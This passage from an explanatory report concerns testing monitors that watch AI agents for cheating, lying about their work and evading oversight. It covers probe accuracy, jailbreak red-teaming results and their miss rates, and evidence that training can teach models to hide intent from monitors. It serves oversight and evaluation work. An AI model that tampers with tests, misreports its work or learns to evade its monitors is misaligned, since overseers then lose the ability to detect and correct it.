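Simple features of the files did almost as well as the activations, which makes the activation probe's score of 0.987 much less impressive than it would look alone. The file features may have had an advantage, because the judge that provided the labels saw some of them. Still, a monitor that combined file features with activations caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 91 to 93% for the probes with an added question. The activation probe also works before the files are finished, with an AUROC of 0.949 when three-quarters of the last turn had been written.

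These results depend heavily on which kinds of cheating the training data includes. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, AUROCs for detecting it were only 0.76 to 0.82. In a new programming environment, the activation probe they had selected fell to 0.634, while a version with attention weighting reached 0.917, even though the selected probe had done better in cross-validation on the original data.

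Most of the agents also had permission to cheat. One prompt included an instruction to make the tests pass by any means necessary. The probes worked about as well on attempts whose prompts had no such wording, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00, so they weren't just detecting the permission.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes another way to get examples. The researchers fine-tuned one version of a model on reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a monitor to distinguish their activations. Jiang and colleagues object that the labels show which version wrote a response, not whether the response contains a hack. The versions may also differ in style and many other ways, and the monitor could be detecting those differences instead.

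### A test plan

Suppose a company wants to test a monitor for a coding agent that might cheat on tasks or lie about its work. The following plan avoids most of the problems above.

1. Run the agent on tasks of realistic length with its real tools. Produce misbehavior in several ways, such as tests that no correct program can pass, pressure to report success, and direct instructions to cheat. Add any real incidents. Report the results for each source separately, because instructed misbehavior may be the easiest to detect.

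2. Base the labels on what happened. An agent that says it ran the tests when the log shows no test run has made a false statement, whatever its motive. Count failed attempts as positives. Have two reviewers read the whole run independently, and report the cases they disagree on separately.

3. Include honest cases that look dishonest. An agent might write dialogue for a lying character, delete a test because the user asked it to, admit that it broke a rule, or report a wrong result in good faith. Also include honest runs of the same scenarios that produced the lies.

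4. Compare the probe with a text monitor that gets everything the agent saw and wrote, including the system prompt and the reasoning. Then give the text monitor the probe's score as well and see whether it improves. Simple file checks and the agent's own answer to "Did you lie?" are cheap enough to include too.

5. Choose a false-alarm budget per task before looking at the results, and set every monitor's threshold on separate honest tasks. A 1% budget needs at least 299 of them. Report how many harmful tasks each monitor catches at that threshold, and how many of those catches come before the damage.

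6. Keep one kind of misbehavior and one environment out of training altogether, and test on them once at the end.

The number of harmful tasks limits how precisely the detection rate can be estimated. If the monitor catches 54 out of 60, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80 to 96%. Sixty carefully checked cases are still more useful than thousands with doubtful labels, because a larger sample doesn't correct systematic labeling errors.

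A probe that only matches the text monitor can still be useful as the first stage of a cascade, because it takes less compute to run. If the text monitor already reads every task, the probe is worth adding only if it catches cases the text monitor misses while staying within the same false-alarm budget.

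## Testing against evasion by users and by models

Most of the error rates so far come from fixed sets of examples. But a user who wants forbidden help can keep changing a request until it gets through, and training might teach a model to avoid its monitor. These threats need separate tests. Published results on evasion by users give very different impressions of how well monitors resist it.

### Red-teaming Anthropic's production system

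Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to red-teamers who could get past the cascade guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, which combines a probe with a text classifier. The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability (0.005 per thousand queries), which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

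Getting answers to six of the eight questions counts as a serious vulnerability, as in the earlier tests. Language models grade the answers, using a checklist for each question based on an unguarded model's answer. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $35,000.

Grading by detail makes sense because an attack can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of a kind that had beaten an earlier system and measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other, where guessing would give 25%. The gap suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage.

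### What the vulnerability rate measures

The rate counts distinct strategies, not successful requests. Anyone with a working strategy can reuse it, so 0.005 per thousand doesn't mean that five in a million harmful requests get through. The rate also depends on how often red-teamers send near-identical queries. These red-teamers averaged 114 queries an hour, so many queries were probably small variations on the previous one. If they had doubled their total number of queries by adding trivial variations, the rate would have halved without the system being any safer.

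One vulnerability is also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If vulnerabilities are randomly distributed among queries, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the 0.019 rate of the oldest system in the comparison. If the production system were only as hard to break as the two-stage cascade before it, which had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, the red-teamers would still have found at most one about half the time. If it were only as hard to break as the oldest system, they would have found at most one 15% of the time. The result is therefore some evidence of progress since the oldest system, but hardly any evidence of progress since the cascade.

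Participants in the reward program found no universal jailbreak for that predecessor either, but experts outside the program found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. A clean result therefore applies to attackers with about the same skill, time and tools as the participants.

The result also applies to the whole system rather than the probe alone. A strategy counts only if Claude answers despite its training to refuse and neither the probe nor the second check stops the answer. Cunningham and colleagues did not report a comparable exercise against the probe alone. The 1.4% attack success rate of their all-layer probe comes from recorded attacks, which were probably written to get past earlier systems. The surrounding software also matters, because bugs in it created effective jailbreaks during development that a better probe would not have prevented.

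### Gemini's results on jailbreaks

Kramár and colleagues report much higher miss rates for cyberattack requests. They tested their monitors on two sets of disguised requests held out from training. They made the first set by applying publicly known jailbreaks to the short attacks in their test set. For the second, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack and checked automatically that the new version still drew a harmful response.

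| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-teaming missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 6.71% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax at test time | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 0.5% | 12.75% |
| Plain attention, MultiMax at test time | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 1.88% | 17.45% |
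| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 11.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 6.71% |

The selected probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on known jailbreaks and much worse on automated red-teaming. It also missed fewer attacks with a known jailbreak than without one, probably because the jailbreak text itself looks suspicious. If so, the probe's 2.41% error rate on known jailbreaks would be a poor guide to how it handles jailbreaks that look ordinary. A tester could check this by adding the same jailbreak text to harmless requests and counting how many the probe flags.

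The gap between the probe and Flash on automated red-teaming is too large to be sampling error. The published rates are all multiples of 1/431, so there were probably 431 cases. If so, the probe missed 183 and Flash missed 89.

Different thresholds may explain some of the gap in miss rates. Flash flags twice as many short hard negatives as the selected probe, so it more often mistakes a security question for an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro flags the same share of hard negatives as the probe, and its miss rate is only nine points lower than the probe's. The version of rolling attention that uses MultiMax at test time flags nearly as many hard negatives as Flash and misses nearly as few rewritten attacks. On ordinary prompts, though, the selected probe raises more false alarms than either language model, so its threshold isn't simply stricter.

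Plain attention with MultiMax at test time has by far the lowest miss rates in the table on both sets of disguised requests, but it is unusable because it also flagged 70% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations and, as reported earlier, a large share of long harmless prompts. Miss rates on jailbreaks are therefore of little use without the false-positive rates at the same threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much these miss rates depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of the rewritten attacks follow a bell curve. A miss rate of 42% then puts the threshold just below the average score. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation would reduce misses to about 25%, and raising it by the same amount would increase them to 62%. For the known jailbreaks, the same two changes would give miss rates of 0.7% and 7%.

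### Attackers who adapt

If an attacker finds wording that lowers the probe's scores, the effect is the same as raising the threshold. A fixed test set can't show how far an attacker could lower the scores, because the people who wrote its requests hadn't seen how this monitor responded.

This applies to both of Google's sets. Kramár and colleagues call the second one adaptive red-teaming, but in the final version Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites each request in a single pass. They first tried a more complicated method, in which the attacking model got feedback and tried again, but it was not significantly better. That is mildly reassuring about one automated attacker, but a person working for a month may learn much more from feedback.

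An attacker may get past a monitor just by trying repeatedly, because misses add up over many attempts as false alarms do over many checks. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 2.41% miss rate would have an even chance of at least one success in 29 attempts and a 91% chance in 100. At a miss rate of 42.46%, the chance would be 67% in two attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. Ten versions of a request may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed in fewer attempts than calculated here.

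An attacker who needs 29 attempts will usually set off many alarms before succeeding. A service that counts alarms per account can therefore act in time, although someone with many accounts can spread the attempts out. Kramár and colleagues suggest combining their probes with measures aimed at users. They acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cite work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

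Google's and Anthropic's figures are compatible because a monitor can miss a large share of individual requests even when strategies that work on most questions are rare. The two companies also studied different harms, and Google tested its monitors without the guarded model's refusals or any later check.

### Training that rewards a silent monitor

Research has shown that models can be trained to avoid triggering activation monitors, including monitors they weren't trained against. The practical concern for developers is that ordinary training might accidentally have the same effect.

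The clearest warning that training can teach models to evade monitors comes from work on text. In 2025, OpenAI found that reasoning models often state their intent to misbehave, for example by writing that they will hack a task. When OpenAI applied strong supervision directly to the written reasoning, models could learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave. If training penalizes a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor doesn't catch, so the penalty alone doesn't favor good behavior over undetected misbehavior.

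Models may also start to reason about monitors without any such penalty. OpenAI found that models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen during some capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. It calls this metagaming, and notes that it is harmless in itself but that a model has to do it before it can deliberately get around a monitor.

In response, OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on written reasoning and to keep measuring how well monitors can read it. This takes care, because the company has disclosed that it accidentally graded models' reasoning during some training. Its evidence made it less concerned about those incidents, but it still expects that enough pressure would make models harder to monitor. OpenAI also aims to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade, according to its account of the internal system that begins with activation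 probes.

### The case for using monitors in training

Developers who keep monitors out of training give up a signal they could use to remove the bad behavior they detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on proxies for good behavior, including monitors of a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). It concedes that such training also partly optimizes for misbehavior that the proxy doesn't reveal.

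Supporters of this view add that concealment may not be the default result in every setup. They would like to keep some signals out of training, but would accept a less independent test if developers could then remove much more bad behavior and the improvement generalized. They argue by analogy that parents seldom avoid teaching a child good behavior just to preserve a fair test of the child's character. Critics reply that developers who optimize hard against each new measure of danger will soon have no useful measures left.

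Both sides are partly right. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate models and ten learn to cheat. A monitor catches nine of them, and the developer discards those nine. The share of cheaters among the remaining models falls from 10% to about 1%, which is a large improvement. But the monitor can't detect the one cheater left, so running it again gives no further information about that model.

That example involves one round of selection among existing models. Reinforcement learning applies selection pressure thousands of times and can produce new behavior, so it carries a greater risk that the model learns to conceal misbehavior. The least risky way to use a monitor in training is probably to have people read the alarms and fix the tasks that made cheating possible. Removing flagged examples from the training data or choosing the version of a model with the fewest alarms applies some selection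 pressure, and including the monitor's score in the reward applies the most.

A sensible default is to keep an activation monitor's score out of the training reward if the developer will rely on the monitor in deployment. Many kinds of cheating can be detected in better ways. For example, the training software can compare a test file with the original and withhold the reward if the agent has tampered with it, which leaves the monitor available as a check. The argument for including the monitor's score is strongest when nothing else detects the behavior, but in that case the developer also has no other way to tell whether the training worked.

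Monitor scores can also influence training indirectly. If a service stops flagged responses and the developer later trains a model on the completed ones, any misbehavior in that data is the kind the monitor missed. The developer therefore needs to track where its training examples came from.

### Held-back monitors

A held-back monitor is not used in training or in choosing between models. If the usual monitor raises fewer alarms after training but the held-back monitor doesn't, the model has probably become better at evading the usual monitor without behaving better.

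Checking one monitor against a second, held-out monitor works only if the two make different mistakes. A second probe trained on the same examples and layer would probably miss the same evasion as the first. Even a probe on different layers is a weak safeguard, because evasion can extend to monitors the model was never exposed to. File checks, a text monitor or people who read whole transcripts are better held-out checks because they rely on evidence other than activations.

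Text monitors may become less useful as an independent check. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent. Models that predict text better in their initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI describes its measures of both abilities as imperfect proxies, but the trend suggests that developers shouldn't rely on written reasoning alone for this check.

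Held-back monitors also become less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer changes the training in response to a held-back monitor's result and tries again, the developer selects slightly for models that pass that monitor. A team can slow this down by using one monitor during development and saving another for a final check before release.

Two monitors can also be used to roughly estimate how many attempts both miss. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 cheating attempts found by monitor A and 50 found by monitor B, with 40 found by both. A caught 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If the monitors' errors are independent, A also caught about 80% of all attempts, so the total is about 75. Together the monitors found 70, so about five attempts escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because attempts concealed well enough to escape one monitor tend to escape the other too.

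### Random samples and retraining

The random samples of unflagged traffic used to check a cascade also help detect evasion, because they don't depend on any monitor. The samples have to be random because if a model has learned to avoid the monitor, its misbehavior will get ordinary scores. Reading only the tasks just below the threshold would miss it.

Suppose a service handles 200,000 tasks a day, and undetected cheating occurs in one of every 2,000. If reviewers read 500 random unflagged tasks a day and recognize cheating when they see it, they would find a case every four days on average and have a 97% chance of finding at least one within two weeks. For much rarer misbehavior, sampling is again too slow, and a developer has to rely on staged incidents.

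The cases that reviewers find are also the best material for retraining. Cases that evaded a monitor can't be collected from its alarms. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

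A retrained monitor will usually catch the attacks it was trained on, so testing it on those attacks shows little. The test needs new attackers, or at least attacks from people whose work was never in the training data. Cunningham and colleagues use automated tests to work quickly on their own systems, but they warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead a team to overfit to a limited set of cases, so they consider regular human red-teaming essential.

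### What a reviewer should ask for

The developer of a monitor usually also designs its tests. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims. The first three are that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an AI system operating there without permission, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. In one such exercise, Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, spent three weeks examining how much agent activity OpenAI's system covered in July 2026 and whether agents could disable it. They found several new vulnerabilities.

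Before trusting a claim that a monitor is robust, a reviewer should ask for the following:

1. A description of the system that the attackers faced, including the guarded model, the thresholds and any second check. If the claim concerns the probe, there should be results for the probe alone.
2. The attackers' skills, hours, tools and rewards, and whether they could see the monitor's verdicts. The developer should also disclose successful attacks from outside the official program.
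3. The definition of a success and the raw counts behind every rate, with a confidence interval. "One in 198,000" is more informative than "0.005 per thousand".
4. False-positive rates at the same thresholds, for ordinary users and for the professionals whose work most resembles an attack.
5. Results from new attackers after the latest change to the monitor or the model.
6. A record of every use of monitor scores in training, including filtering data and choosing between versions of a model, together with results from a monitor that had no such use.
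7. The share of traffic that the monitor covers, including internal use. A monitor that catches 95% of misbehavior but reads only 60% of the traffic catches 57% overall, if misbehavior is equally common everywhere.
8. The number of unflagged cases that reviewers read, how they chose them and what they found.
9. Tests of the whole path from alarm to response, using staged incidents in the live system. A high score is useless if a software error keeps the alarm from stopping the action or reaching the person on duty.
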